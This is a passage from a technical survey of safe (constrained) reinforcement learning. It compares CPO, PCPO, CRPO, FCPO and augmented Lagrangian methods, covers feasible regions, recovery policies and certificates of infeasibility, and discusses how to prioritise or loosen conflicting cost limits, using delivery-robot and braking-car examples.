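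The theory reflects this risk. For a policy that already meets the limit, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove the same bound on the next policy's cost as CPO has. For a policy that violates it, they replace δ in the bound with δ + c²/(2s). The added term weakens the guarantee, and it exceeds δ exactly when CPO's test fails and CPO would use its recovery step. With the delivery robot's numbers the added term is 1.78, against a δ of 0.01, so in a longer task the bound would be about 13 times as loose, other things being equal. The proofs also assume that the set of policies meeting the limit is closed and convex. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues concede that the real set may not be convex but argue that the linear approximation is accurate enough when δ is small, which addresses the concern for the reward step but not for a long projection.

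Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks, with five runs each. In one traffic task, the agent controlled the lights on a grid of roads and was not supposed to keep a light red for more than seven seconds. PCPO was the only algorithm that learned to meet the limits in every task. For the same improvement in reward, it accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO in the simplest circle task and 15 times less in the simplest gathering task. Part of this advantage may come from the setting of δ. All the algorithms ran with δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value Achiam and colleagues had used, which makes each of CPO's recovery steps a tenth as long but does not shorten PCPO's projections in the same way.

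Projecting by parameter distance generally met the limits more closely, while projecting by KL divergence gave steadier gains in reward.

### Switching between reward steps and cost steps

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses neither multipliers nor projections. In each round, its algorithm estimates every expected cost. If none exceeds its threshold by more than a tolerance η, the algorithm adds the current policy to a list and takes one step to increase the reward. Otherwise, it picks one of the costs that do and takes one step to reduce it. At the end, it returns a policy drawn at random from the list.

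The list matters because the latest policy may violate a limit. Suppose the delivery robot has only the harm limit, starts at p = 0.9, and uses a tolerance of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1 with the natural policy gradient, the update that Xu and colleagues analyse. Ten cost steps bring p down to 0.309. A reward step then raises it to 0.449, two cost steps return it to 0.309, and the cycle repeats. Two of the three policies in the cycle violate the limit, so a designer who deployed the latest policy would probably get one that does. The algorithm lists only the policy at 0.309, which has a harm of 1.93 and a reward of 5.86.

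For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the loss of reward and the violation of each limit are at most of order

√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of rounds. The starting policy need not be feasible. Nor does the bound contain ξ, the room to spare that appears in the bounds for multiplier methods. It does require accurate cost estimates, a tolerance that shrinks as T grows, and a best feasible policy π* to compare against.

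The proof uses π* to show that the list cannot stay short. When the algorithm takes a cost step, the current policy exceeds the relevant limit by more than η, up to estimation error, while π* meets it. Each cost step therefore gains at least about η relative to π*. Because the total gain has a fixed bound, the algorithm can spend nearly all its rounds on cost steps only if the listed policies already earn at least as much reward as π*.

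In two simulated tasks, one balancing and one swinging, each with two cost limits, CRPO brought the costs below their limits faster than a multiplier method with a tuned step size. It was also insensitive to the tolerance, with almost identical learning curves in the swinging task for tolerances from 0.5 to 10.

### Making every update solvable with slack variables

A fourth method, Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), keeps the trust region but needs no separate recovery step. Sun, Jiang and colleagues presented it in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (AAMAS 2026). FCPO gives each limit a slack variable that absorbs any remaining violation, so the update always has a solution. It then subtracts σ times the total violation from the reward. This penalty is "exact", meaning it leaves the best feasible policy unchanged once σ exceeds the optimal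 multipliers. A high enough cap on multipliers has the same effect.

While a single limit remains violated, FCPO's update moves along H⁻¹(g − σb), whereas CPO's recovery step moves along −H⁻¹b. The two directions approach each other as σ grows, but with a moderate σ the reward still influences FCPO's path back. In practice, Sun and colleagues solve the problem by alternating between updates to the policy, the slack variables and a set of multipliers. They limit changes in the policy by clipping, as in Proximal Policy Optimization.

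Their main theorem is that, for a sufficiently large σ, total violation never increases from one policy to the next, and once a policy meets the limits, later policies also meet them while reward improves. The theorem covers an idealised algorithm that penalises every change to the policy and solves each optimisation problem exactly. The practical version replaces that penalty with a trust region because the idealised steps could be very small. Its bound on violation has the same error term as CPO's, plus the violation that the slack variable allows.

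Sun and colleagues compared five algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO's average cost was within the limit on six tasks. CPO met the limit on four tasks, and the other three algorithms met it on three each. FCPO exceeded the limit on two navigation tasks, PointGoal (29.80) and CarGoal (31.36). The CarGoal limit was attainable, since two of the other algorithms met it, though one of them earned almost no reward. Raising σ from 5 to 40 did not bring FCPO's cost below 25 on either task, which suggests that too weak a penalty was not the cause.

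These results should be treated with some caution, partly because the models were trained with a single fixed seed, although the evaluation used ten random seeds. FCPO's cost on one circle task was 13.70 with a standard deviation of 23.15, so some runs must have gone well over the limit even though the average did not. The results table also lists identical figures, including the standard deviations, for CPO and another algorithm on CarCircle, which looks like a copying error.

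### The same methods under conflicting limits

When both limits are 2, the delivery robot has no feasible set to return to. The methods still produce policies, and which limit those policies violate depends on implementation details.

| Method and setting | p | Harm | Delay | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, reducing the larger violation | around 1/2 | about 2.5 | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| PCPO, projecting onto the harm limit last | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
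| PCPO, projecting onto the delay limit last | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| CRPO, checking harm first | around 1/3 | about 2 | about 3 | about 6 |
| CRPO, checking delay first | around 2/3 | about 3 | about 2 | about 8 |
| FCPO, with σ above 2 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

CPO's test fails at every update, whatever the size of the trust region, so the reward never influences the policy. The published recovery formula handles only one limit, so the designer has to decide how to extend it to two. Reducing the sum of the two violations fails because the sum is constant between p = 1/3 and p = 2/3, where its gradient is zero and the formula divides by zero. Reducing the larger violation makes p step back and forth across 1/2.

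For several limits, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest projecting onto each in turn, which finds a policy that meets them all if one exists. No such policy exists here, so the projections alternate between p = 1/3 and p = 2/3 indefinitely. The resulting policy exactly meets whichever limit comes last in the code and exceeds the other by 1.

CRPO does the reverse and favours the limit it checks first. Xu and colleagues allow any violated limit to be chosen, so the order does not affect their theorem when a feasible policy exists. When the limits conflict, the order determines which one is violated. If CRPO chooses between violated limits at random, p wanders between 1/3 and 2/3.

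CRPO's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the theorem has no π* to compare with. The argument that the list must grow fails for the same reason. At every p, at least one cost exceeds its limit by 0.5 or more, so with a tolerance below 0.5, no policy ever enters the list, the robot never takes a reward step, and the algorithm has nothing to return. If a program did return a policy, it would come from a fallback the programmer had added.

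A larger tolerance hides the problem. If η is 1, both limits are in effect raised to 3, so every policy between p = 1/3 and p = 2/3 passes, and reward steps push the robot towards p = 2/3. In the theorem, η shrinks towards zero as training lengthens, but the experiments used a fixed value. A designer who also fixes η should check that every limit can safely be exceeded by that amount.

FCPO maximises the same penalised reward as a learner with capped multipliers, so it also arrives at p = 2/3. Its guarantee that total violation never increases offers little protection here, because a robot that starts at p = 1/3 can move to p = 2/3 without changing total violation, even though the move breaks the harm limit it had met.

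### States from which violation is unavoidable

So far, returning to the feasible set has meant changing the policy's parameters. When a constraint must hold at every step, the agent can also reach a physical state from which no policy can avoid violating it. Consider a car that travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At a distance of 8 metres it has not hit anything yet, but a collision is certain, and full braking only reduces the speed of impact to about 4.5 metres per second.

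The maximum feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can meet the constraint forever. For this car, it contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/10. Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which that policy avoids violating the constraint. A policy that brakes late has a smaller region than one that brakes early, and a randomly initialised policy's region may be almost empty.

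Yang, Zheng and colleagues distinguish two conditions. A state is initially feasible if some policy starting from it meets the written constraint now. It is endlessly feasible if such a policy will also exist at every later step. The difference matters when the written constraint covers only a short period ahead. If the car is 12 metres from an obstacle and the constraint forbids only collisions within the next second, the car can continue at full speed and satisfy it. After that second, however, the car is 2 metres from the obstacle and needs 10 metres to stop, so it can no longer brake in time.

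Their emergency-braking simulation shows this failure in a planner that repeatedly optimises the next five steps and carries out only the first. The car's actual path departs from the planned one because the planning horizon is too short. By step 4 the car is braking as hard as it can, but it is already too late to avoid a crash. A longer horizon removes the problem. In a learned policy, a similar failure can come from incomplete training, and more training then enlarges the feasible region. A designer who sees a crash therefore needs to know which of the two caused it, because more training will not correct a constraint that covers too few future steps.

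### Estimating a feasible region

The car's stopping distance has a formula, but most tasks offer nothing so simple. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use a feasibility function F(x), which condenses all future constraints into one number for each state x. It is zero or negative exactly when the current policy, starting from x, never violates the constraint. One example is the discounted count of future violations,

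F(x) = Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ),

where c is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 elsewhere. The agent can estimate this function in the same way as an ordinary value function, by repeatedly applying the rule

F(x) ← c(x) + γ F(x′),

where x′ is the state that follows x. If F starts at zero everywhere, the first pass marks the crash states. The second marks the states one step before a crash, and each further pass carries the warning back by one more step. The largest error shrinks by at least a factor of γ per pass, so the estimates converge whatever the starting guess.

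In practice the boundary of the region is hard to locate. A safe state has a value of exactly 0, which a neural network will rarely output, so the designer has to treat small positive values as safe. But distant violations also produce small values. With γ = 0.99, a state whose only violation is 500 steps ahead has a value of 0.0066, so a designer using a cutoff of 0.01 would classify it as safe.

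Other feasibility functions, including Hamilton–Jacobi reachability functions, reduce this difficulty. A reachability function gives the worst value of the constraint function along the path, such as the smallest distance to the obstacle. It is negative when the car stops with distance to spare, so it distinguishes a comfortable stop from a narrow one.

Both approaches estimate feasibility only for the agent's current policy. A positive F means that this policy will violate the constraint, but a better policy may still satisfy it. Early in training, the estimated region can therefore be far smaller than the maximum feasible region.

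### Separate recovery policies

An agent can use such an estimate while it acts. One design trains two policies, a task policy to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to avoid violations. A monitor switches control to the recovery policy when the state becomes dangerous and back to the task policy once the danger has passed. CPO's recovery step, by contrast, changes the policy between batches of experience, so it cannot prevent an imminent crash.

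The monitor has to use the recovery policy's feasible region. If it used the task policy's region, it would take control almost everywhere at the start of training, when the task policy is still poor, and the task policy would get little experience to learn from. For the car, a recovery policy of full braking is safe from any distance of at least v²/10, which is 10 metres at 10 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers a metre between checks, so the monitor should take over when the distance falls below 11 metres.

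The arrangement works only if the recovery policy is good enough and takes over in time. Once the car is 8 metres away, changing policies does not help. A recovery policy also does not resolve a conflict between constraints. If another vehicle is following too closely, braking and continuing may each cause a collision. The delivery robot has a similar problem because it has a single state and each route exceeds one of its limits.

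### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier weights the cost equally in every state. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can make a policy too cautious in safe states while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones. Giving each state its own multiplier λ(x) would avoid this, but a continuous task has infinitely many states. Researchers therefore train a neural network to output the multiplier for the agent's current state.

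The ordinary multiplier update works poorly for such a network. Multipliers already tend to lag behind the policy and overshoot, and a network spreads each error to neighbouring states. In the simplest case the multiplier is a weighted sum of features, λ(x) = wᵀφ(x). If a gradient step responds to a violation of size v at state x, then the multiplier at another state y changes by

α v φ(x)ᵀφ(y),

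where α is the step size. A crash at 8 metres can therefore raise the penalty at 12 metres, where the car could still stop. The opposite error also occurs. As the policy changes, it visits some dangerous states less often, and later updates can erase the penalties that the network had learned for them.

Zhang and colleagues propose two changes, in a framework they call ALaM. The first adds a quadratic penalty on violations to the policy's objective, with strength ρ. The weight on F at state x becomes

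max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

so the policy responds to a violation at once, before the multiplier has caught up. The proportional term in a PID controller damps oscillation in much the same way.

The second change is to train the network by ordinary supervised regression. A gradient step on its parameters does not produce the intended change in the multipliers, because the result also depends on the shape of the network. ALaM instead calculates the multiplier each sampled state should have after the update, which is the weight above evaluated for the new policy, and trains the network to output it.

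Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and that if the method then converges to a policy, that policy is feasible and optimal. They also report better safety and higher returns than existing methods. The optimality result does not apply to a starting state from which every policy violates the constraint. If F at such a state is 0.5 and ρ is 1, the target multiplier rises by 0.5 every round and reaches 50 after 100 rounds. The network may then also increase the penalty at nearby states that are still safe.

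The choice of feasibility function also affects whether the multiplier can fall. If F is the discounted count of violations, it can never be negative, so the target multiplier can never fall. An excessive penalty would then remain even after the policy had learned to avoid the danger. Strict feasibility fails for the same reason, since it requires a policy with F below zero. A reachability function avoids the problem because it becomes negative once the car reliably stops short of the obstacle, which allows the multiplier to fall.

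## Detecting infeasibility and finding the least-violating policy

A violation that persists through long training does not prove that a limit is impossible to meet. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can use linear programming to find either a feasible policy or a short proof that none exists. If none exists, designers usually choose a policy that violates the limits as little as possible, and that choice depends on how they measure violation.

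### Proving that no policy meets the limits

One policy that meets the limits is enough to prove them feasible, but a proof of infeasibility has to rule out every policy. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, shows that a single vector can provide this proof. The system Ax ≤ b with x ≥ 0 has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0. If a solution x existed, weighting the inequalities in Ax ≤ b by the entries of y and adding them would give yᵀAx ≤ bᵀy < 0, but Aᵀy ≥ 0 and x ≥ 0 imply yᵀAx ≥ 0.

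Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, use the lemma to produce certificates, which are proofs that anyone can check without trusting the software that found them. They treat the probability of reaching certain states and long-run average payoffs, but the same argument works for discounted costs. A certificate of infeasibility then consists of a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 for each limit and a number V(s) for each state. For every state s and action a, they must satisfy

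V(s) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the last sum runs over the next states s′. They must also satisfy

Σ ρ(s) V(s) > Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ,

where the sum on the left runs over the starting states.

Applying the first inequality at every step of a run shows that every policy starting in s has a weighted cost of at least V(s). By the second inequality, this lower bound is greater than Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ, the highest weighted cost a policy could have while meeting every limit. So no policy starting in s meets every limit.

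For the delivery robot with both limits at 2, the weights are both 1. The episode ends after one choice, so there is no future term, and V is the combined harm and delay of either route, which is 5. V therefore exceeds the combined limit of 4.

Linear programming finds a certificate in polynomial time, and checking it takes one inequality per state-action pair, plus the final comparison. Baier and colleagues consider this check important because verification software has contained bugs. They also locate conflicts by extracting from a certificate a set of states that is enough to prove the result even if everything outside the set is harmless, and they use mixed-integer programming to find the smallest such set. For a robot that serves a whole city, the set might be the approach to one bridge. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier,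 Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates and witnesses to requirements on entire infinite runs, such as a server eventually answering every request.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) already used a linear program to decide whether a policy can meet a given set of targets, and to construct the policy if so. For large problems, *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) replaces the single program with a series of ordinary decision problems, each with one weighted objective. After solving each one, the algorithm looks for new weights that separate the targets from everything the policies found so far can achieve.

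The delivery example takes three rounds. The first puts all the weight on harm, and the best policy is route B. Its harm is within the limit, so this round does not prove infeasibility. Route B exceeds only the delay limit, so the second round puts all the weight on delay and finds route A. The weights that separate all mixtures of the two routes from the limits are equal, and the third round uses them to produce the certificate above. If some mixture had met both limits, the algorithm would have found a feasible policy instead.

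### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate of infeasibility applies only to the model from which the designer computed it. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example of a feasible problem whose approximation is infeasible. The problem has one state and two actions, and each action incurs one of two costs. With a discount factor of 1/2, the two expected totals always sum to 2. Both limits are 1, so choosing each action with equal probability meets them exactly. Suppose the designer cuts the problem off after T steps and tightens the limits to allow for the costs left out. The truncated costs sum to 2 − 1/2^(T−1), but the tightened limits sum to only 2 − 1/2^(T−2), so the approximation is infeasible at every horizon. At T = 10 the limits fall short by only about 0.002, so a very small gap in a certificate should make the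 designer suspect the approximation.

A learning agent has estimates instead of a model, so the size of the gap matters here too. With a gap of 1, the delivery robot's certificate remains valid if every estimate of harm and delay is off by less than 0.5. Coverage is the harder problem, because the inequality for V must hold for every action, including those the agent has never tried, and an untried route might be low in both harm and delay.

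Certificates also assume that the agent may randomise. If both limits are 2.5, a delivery robot whose software cannot randomise cannot meet them, yet no certificate of infeasibility exists. Its designer would have to prove that the robot cannot meet the limits by checking its policies one by one or by using integer programming.

### Finding which limits conflict

When there are many limits, the designer also wants to know which ones make the problem infeasible. A limit with weight zero in the certificate plays no part in that proof of infeasibility. The remaining limits conflict, but some of them may be unnecessary to the conflict. The designer therefore looks for an irreducible conflict, a set of limits that no policy can meet together, but where dropping any one of them would let some policy meet the rest.

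A simple way to find which limits conflict is to remove each one in turn and test the rest. If the rest are still infeasible, the limit stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Suppose the delivery robot also has a battery limit of 4.5, and that route A uses 3 units of charge and route B uses 5, so p must be at least 1/4. Without the harm limit, any p from 2/3 upwards works. Without the delay limit, any p between 1/4 and 1/3 works. Without the battery limit, the problem is still infeasible. The conflict is therefore between harm and delay, and a bigger battery would not make the problem feasible.

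This takes m tests for m limits. It finds one irreducible conflict, though not necessarily the one with the fewest limits. Other conflicts may remain after the designer resolves it.

Testing limits in pairs can miss infeasibility, because every pair may be feasible when the full set is not. For example, the robot might have three routes, each of which disturbs a different street, and a rule that no street may be disturbed on more than 30 percent of trips. It can satisfy the limits for any two streets by taking the third route on at least 40 percent of trips. But the three limits together allow only 90 percent of trips, so the robot cannot satisfy all of them.

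### Measuring the gap between the two sets

Grontas and colleagues combine the test for infeasibility with the search for a compromise. Recall that the occupancy measures that policies can produce form a convex set, D, and that those that satisfy the limits form another, C. The algorithm splits the problem into one step for each set. It keeps a running vector w, with an entry for each pair of state and action, and repeats three steps:

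1. Find the d in D that best balances high reward against closeness to w.
2. Find the z in C closest to 2d − w.
3. Replace w with w + z − d.

If the sets intersect, then under mild conditions d and z converge to the same optimal point. If they do not, w diverges, but it does so at a steady rate. The difference between one w and the next converges to v, the shortest vector that leads from a point of C to a point of D. This is the minimal displacement vector. Moving the whole of C by v is the smallest shift that makes the two sets touch. (The paper's formula for the shifted problem subtracts v, but its definition of v implies addition.)

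In the delivery example, w has an entry for each route and starts at (0, 0). Suppose the weight on reward, σ, is 0.01. Then z is (0.4, 0.4) in every round, while d is (0.53, 0.47) in the first round and (0.5, 0.5) after that. From the second round on, both entries of w fall by 0.1 per round indefinitely. So v is (0.1, 0.1), and the robot takes each route half the time. When C has flat sides, as it does with ordinary cost limits, the policies converge to the one with the highest reward in the shifted problem.

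The length of v, about 0.14, is a distance between occupancy measures, not an amount of harm or delay. The change in each limit is the sum of v's entries, each multiplied by its cost under that constraint. This gives 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 for harm and also 0.5 for delay, so both limits rise to 2.5. In other problems v can have negative entries, and the shift may then tighten a limit that isn't involved in the conflict.

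Measuring distance this way has the advantage of not depending on the units of cost, since multiplying both a cost and its limit by ten leaves C unchanged. But the distance does depend on how the designer describes the actions. If the software lists route A as two actions with identical costs, one for each side of the street, the nearest policy takes route A on 53.3 percent of trips instead of 50 percent. Harm rises to 2.6 and delay falls to 2.4, although the streets are the same.

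In practice, Grontas and colleagues declare a problem infeasible when d has almost stopped moving but still violates a limit. They do not rely on the changes in w, because these can stay near the wrong value for many iterations. Their test is sensible but does not prove infeasibility, since a feasible problem that converges very slowly would look the same. The estimate of v can provide a proof. In an infeasible problem, the smallest value of vᵀd over D is greater than the largest value of vᵀz over C. Finding the first value is an unconstrained decision problem, and finding the second is a linear program if the limits are linear. For the delivery robot, the two values are 0.1 and 0.08. Any vector with such a gap proves infeasibility, so the estimate of v need not be exact.

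### What the grid agent did under impossible limits

The earlier grid example, with 625 cells and 45 obstacles, shows these compromises in a larger problem. The time cost is 1 if the agent never arrives, and 0.396 if it takes the fastest route and ignores the obstacles. Grontas and colleagues tried four pairs of limits.

| Time limit | Collision limit | Feasible? | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
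| 0.9 | 0.001 | Yes | Reaches the destination |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | Yes | Takes a longer path to stay clear of obstacles |
| 0.9 | 0.00002 | No | Avoids obstacles, and heads for the destination only if it ends up nearby |
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | No | Randomises between an insufficiently safe path to the destination and wandering in an obstacle-free area |

With the time limit at 0.9, the least-violating policy largely gives up on the task. With the stricter limit of 0.6, giving up would cause a much larger violation, so the agent sometimes takes the risky path. Tightening the time limit therefore makes the agent less safe, even though the collision limit is unchanged.

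The last policy is also a poor compromise on any individual run, because the agent either takes a path that is too dangerous or fails to arrive. Only the average over runs falls between the two. A designer might well prefer that the agent stay at the start and ask for help, but neither limit encodes that preference.

The method requires knowing the transition probabilities exactly. It also stores a separate number for each state-action pair, so it does not extend directly to neural networks. Some combinations of limits were numerically difficult and needed smaller tolerances and a smaller σ.

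### Augmented Lagrangian methods

Augmented Lagrangian methods also find a compromise, but they measure the gap in units of cost. They add a quadratic penalty to the usual multipliers. In each round, the algorithm finds the policy that maximises

J(π) − (1/2β) Σᵢ max(0, λᵢ + β(Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ))²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. It then updates each multiplier to max(0, λᵢ + β(Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ)).

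With β = 1 and both multipliers starting at zero, the delivery robot always takes route A in the first round, which raises the harm multiplier to 2 and leaves the delay multiplier at 0. From the second round on, the best policy is p = 1/2, and both multipliers rise by 0.5 per round forever. The latest policy is therefore the compromise itself, which the primal-dual method reached only as an average over alternating policies.

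In *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025) prove that this behaviour is general. In a convex problem, the method converges to solutions of the "closest feasible problem", which have the best objective value among the points that minimise the sum of squared violations. If the original problem is feasible, the smallest sum is zero and the method solves the original problem.

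The proof treats the method as a series of steps on the dual problem. When the limits conflict, the dual has no minimum and the multipliers diverge, but their change per round, divided by β, converges to the smallest possible vector of violations. For the delivery robot, this vector is (0.5, 0.5). Its entries also serve as weights in a certificate that the limits conflict. The weighted sum of any policy's violations is at least the vector's squared length, which is greater than zero, so no policy can meet every limit. In the primal-dual method, the growth of the multipliers was only a symptom of the conflict, but here it also gives the conflict's size and direction.

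The theorem requires that the objective and constraints have no common recession direction, which roughly means the solutions cannot go to infinity. A finite CMDP always satisfies this because its occupancy measures form a bounded set. An earlier theorem, in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021), also assumed that the dual of the shifted problem has a solution. Andrews and colleagues need a condition of this kind only to prove how fast the method converges. Linear problems satisfy that condition, and with a constant penalty, their error after k rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

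The theorem's conditions are harder to meet in reinforcement learning. The problem is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the parameters of a neural network, so training may settle on a policy that is only locally the closest to satisfying the constraints. The theorem also requires the errors in each round to shrink quickly. With a constant penalty, it is enough for them to fall slightly faster than 1/k². A learner that estimates its costs from the same number of episodes in every round does not meet this condition, because its errors do not shrink.

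### How units decide who bears the violation

The policy that minimises the sum of squared violations depends on the units of each cost. In the original units, it splits the delivery robot's violation equally between harm and delay, at p = 1/2. Suppose an engineer instead records delay in units a tenth as large, so that the delays and their limit are ten times as big. The same policies still satisfy the limit, but each squared delay violation counts a hundred times as much, and the minimising policy becomes p = 0.663. In the original units, harm then exceeds its limit by 0.99 and delay by 0.01.

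If the unit of delay shrinks by a factor of k, the share of the violation that falls on harm is k²/(1 + k²). Other measures of violation divide it differently.

| What the policy minimises | p | Harm | Delay | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared violations | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Sum of squares, delay in units a tenth as large | 0.663 | 2.99 | 2.01 | 7.98 |
| Larger of the two violations | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
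| Plain sum of violations, then highest reward | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Harm violation first, then delay violation | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Delay violation first, then harm violation | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Dividing each violation by its limit is a common way to remove the units, but it introduces another arbitrary weight, because strict limits count for far more than loose ones regardless of how serious the violations are. In the grid experiment, a collision probability of 0.0001 would exceed the limit of 0.00002 by 400 percent, while never arriving would exceed the time limit of 0.9 by only 11 percent. That may be the right priority, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

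It makes more sense to scale the costs by their consequences. The designer can ask how much extra delay would be as bad as one extra unit of harm, and scale the costs so these amounts are equal. The choice of norm then depends on how the damage grows. A plain sum suits damage that rises in proportion to the excess, as when each additional late parcel requires the same refund. A sum of squares suits damage that accelerates, so that two small excesses are better than one large one. Minimising the largest violation makes sense when the limits protect different people and the designer does not want any one group to bear most of the burden.

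All these measures apply to expected costs. At p = 1/2 the robot's average harm is 2.5, but each trip causes a harm of either 4 or 1. If damage grows more than proportionally with the harm on a single trip, squaring the violation of the average does not account for this, and the designer would have to change the cost function itself.

### Putting one constraint first

Some designers will not trade violations of one constraint against violations of another, such as hitting a pedestrian against braking uncomfortably hard. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* ranks the constraints instead, by dividing them into a high-priority and a low-priority group with separate penalties and letting the ratio of the low penalty to the high one shrink to zero. In convex problems, the method satisfies the high-priority constraints exactly,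 minimises the violation of the others, and only then improves the objective. The theorem assumes that the high-priority constraints are feasible by themselves. If they conflict with one another, the designer again needs a measure of violation within that group.

For the delivery robot, putting harm first leads to p = 1/3, but the robot approaches this policy gradually as the penalty on harm grows relative to the penalty on delay. If the harm penalty is R times the delay penalty, the target harm violation is 1/(1 + R). This gives the equal split at R = 1 and harm of about 2.02 at R = 45.

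The paper tests the idea in a simulation of a car on a closed track, where a pedestrian may suddenly appear at a crossing. A neural network learns to imitate an expert driver from 1,000 recorded trips. The low-priority constraint caps total acceleration, including braking, at 2.5. The high-priority constraint requires the car to brake hard enough to stop before it reaches a visible pedestrian. If the pedestrian appears too close to the car, the car cannot satisfy both constraints. The expert brakes at a random deceleration between 2 and 3 and sometimes fails to stop in time.

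| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Trained with the acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Trained with both constraints at equal priority | 14% |
| Trained with pedestrian safety first | 0% |

With the acceleration limit alone, the car hits more pedestrians than the expert does because it has learned not to use the hardest braking. When both constraints have equal priority, the car violates both, but less than the expert does. These results fit the theory, but the theory does not strictly cover them because the set of policies a neural network can represent is not convex.

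The experiment is also small. The evaluation used 2,000 simulated trips per method, so even if a pedestrian had appeared on every trip, zero collisions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent. More importantly, the comparison does not include a fixed but unequal pair of penalties. The hierarchical method kept the pedestrian penalty at 15 and reduced the acceleration penalty from 5 to 1/3 over 15 rounds, for a final ratio of 45. A constant ratio of 45 might have prevented the collisions just as well, so the experiment supports giving pedestrians much more weight but provides little evidence on whether the ranking must be strict. The network also learned by imitation from recorded situations, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions affect which situations it encounters.

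### When a strict ranking costs too much

Under a strict ranking, even a tiny improvement in the higher-ranked constraint justifies any loss in the lower one. This seems tolerable in the original delivery example, where avoiding each unit of harm adds one unit of delay. Suppose instead that route A has a harm of 2.02 and a delay of 1, and route B has a harm of 1.99 and a delay of 40, with both limits still 2. Always taking route A meets the delay limit and exceeds the harm limit by 1 percent. If harm ranks first, the robot can take route A on at most a third of its trips. Taking it that often lowers harm from 2.02 to 2.00 and raises delay from 1 to 27.

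Few designers would want this, especially since the estimate of harm could easily be wrong by more than 0.02. A large but finite ratio of penalties avoids the problem. With a ratio of 45, the robot takes route A on about 97 percent of its trips, with a harm of about 2.02 and a delay of almost exactly 2. The same ratio gives harm nearly full priority in the original example, where each unit of harm reduced adds a moderate amount of delay.

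A strict ranking is easier to defend when the higher-ranked limit is a legal requirement or protects someone who has not agreed to the trade. It also spares the designer from stating an exchange rate, which may be impossible to justify for injuries. These reasons are strongest when the limit marks a real boundary, such as the distance at which a car can still stop, and weaker when it is a round number like 2 and nothing in particular changes between 2.00 and 2.02.

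Designers can also keep the ranking but allow a tolerance, so that the lower-ranked constraint matters once the higher-ranked one is no more than, say, 0.05 over its limit. The robot in the last example could then always take route A. But in the original example it would use the whole tolerance, averaging a harm of 2.05 and a delay of 2.95, so the tolerance has the same effect as raising the harm limit.

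## Choosing thresholds and deciding which to loosen

Every measure of violation is calculated against fixed limits. When the limits conflict, the designer has to loosen at least one of them, and choosing which requires knowing what each limit was meant to guarantee and how much reward the policy loses by meeting it.

### What a threshold commits the designer to

A threshold in a CMDP normally limits an average over episodes. A harm limit of 2 lets the delivery robot take route A on a third of its trips, even though each of those trips causes a harm of 4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a limit soft, because some episodes may exceed it if others stay below it. It calls a limit hard when it equals the lowest cost of any episode, because no episode can then fall below the limit to offset one that exceeds it. The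 robot's harm limit becomes hard at 1, which only route B meets.

Chance can make a hard limit impossible to meet. If route B caused a harm of 0 on half its trips and 2 on the other half, the lowest harm on any trip would be 0, but no policy could average less than 1.

An average also treats a rare severe event like many mild ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that this can lead to riskier behaviour, and they propose also measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps. Designers can instead limit the probability of a high total cost or the average cost over the worst fraction of runs, two options that Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For the delivery robot with only a harm limit, a limit of 2 means very different things depending on which of these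 quantities it applies to.

| The limit of 2 applies to | Highest share of trips on route A | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm over all trips | 1/3 | 6 |
| Harm on at least 90% of trips | 1/10 | 4.6 |
| Average harm over the worst tenth of trips | 1/30 | 4.2 |
| Harm on every trip | 0 | 4 |

How strict a threshold is also depends on the horizon and on whether costs are discounted. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 on 2.5 percent of its steps, spread evenly. Its undiscounted total over 1,000 steps is 25, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its discounted total is only about 2.5. A designer who copies a limit of 25 from an undiscounted problem into a discounted one therefore allows ten times as many unsafe steps. Similarly, a limit per episode does not limit harm per day, because a robot that makes twice as many trips does twice as much harm.

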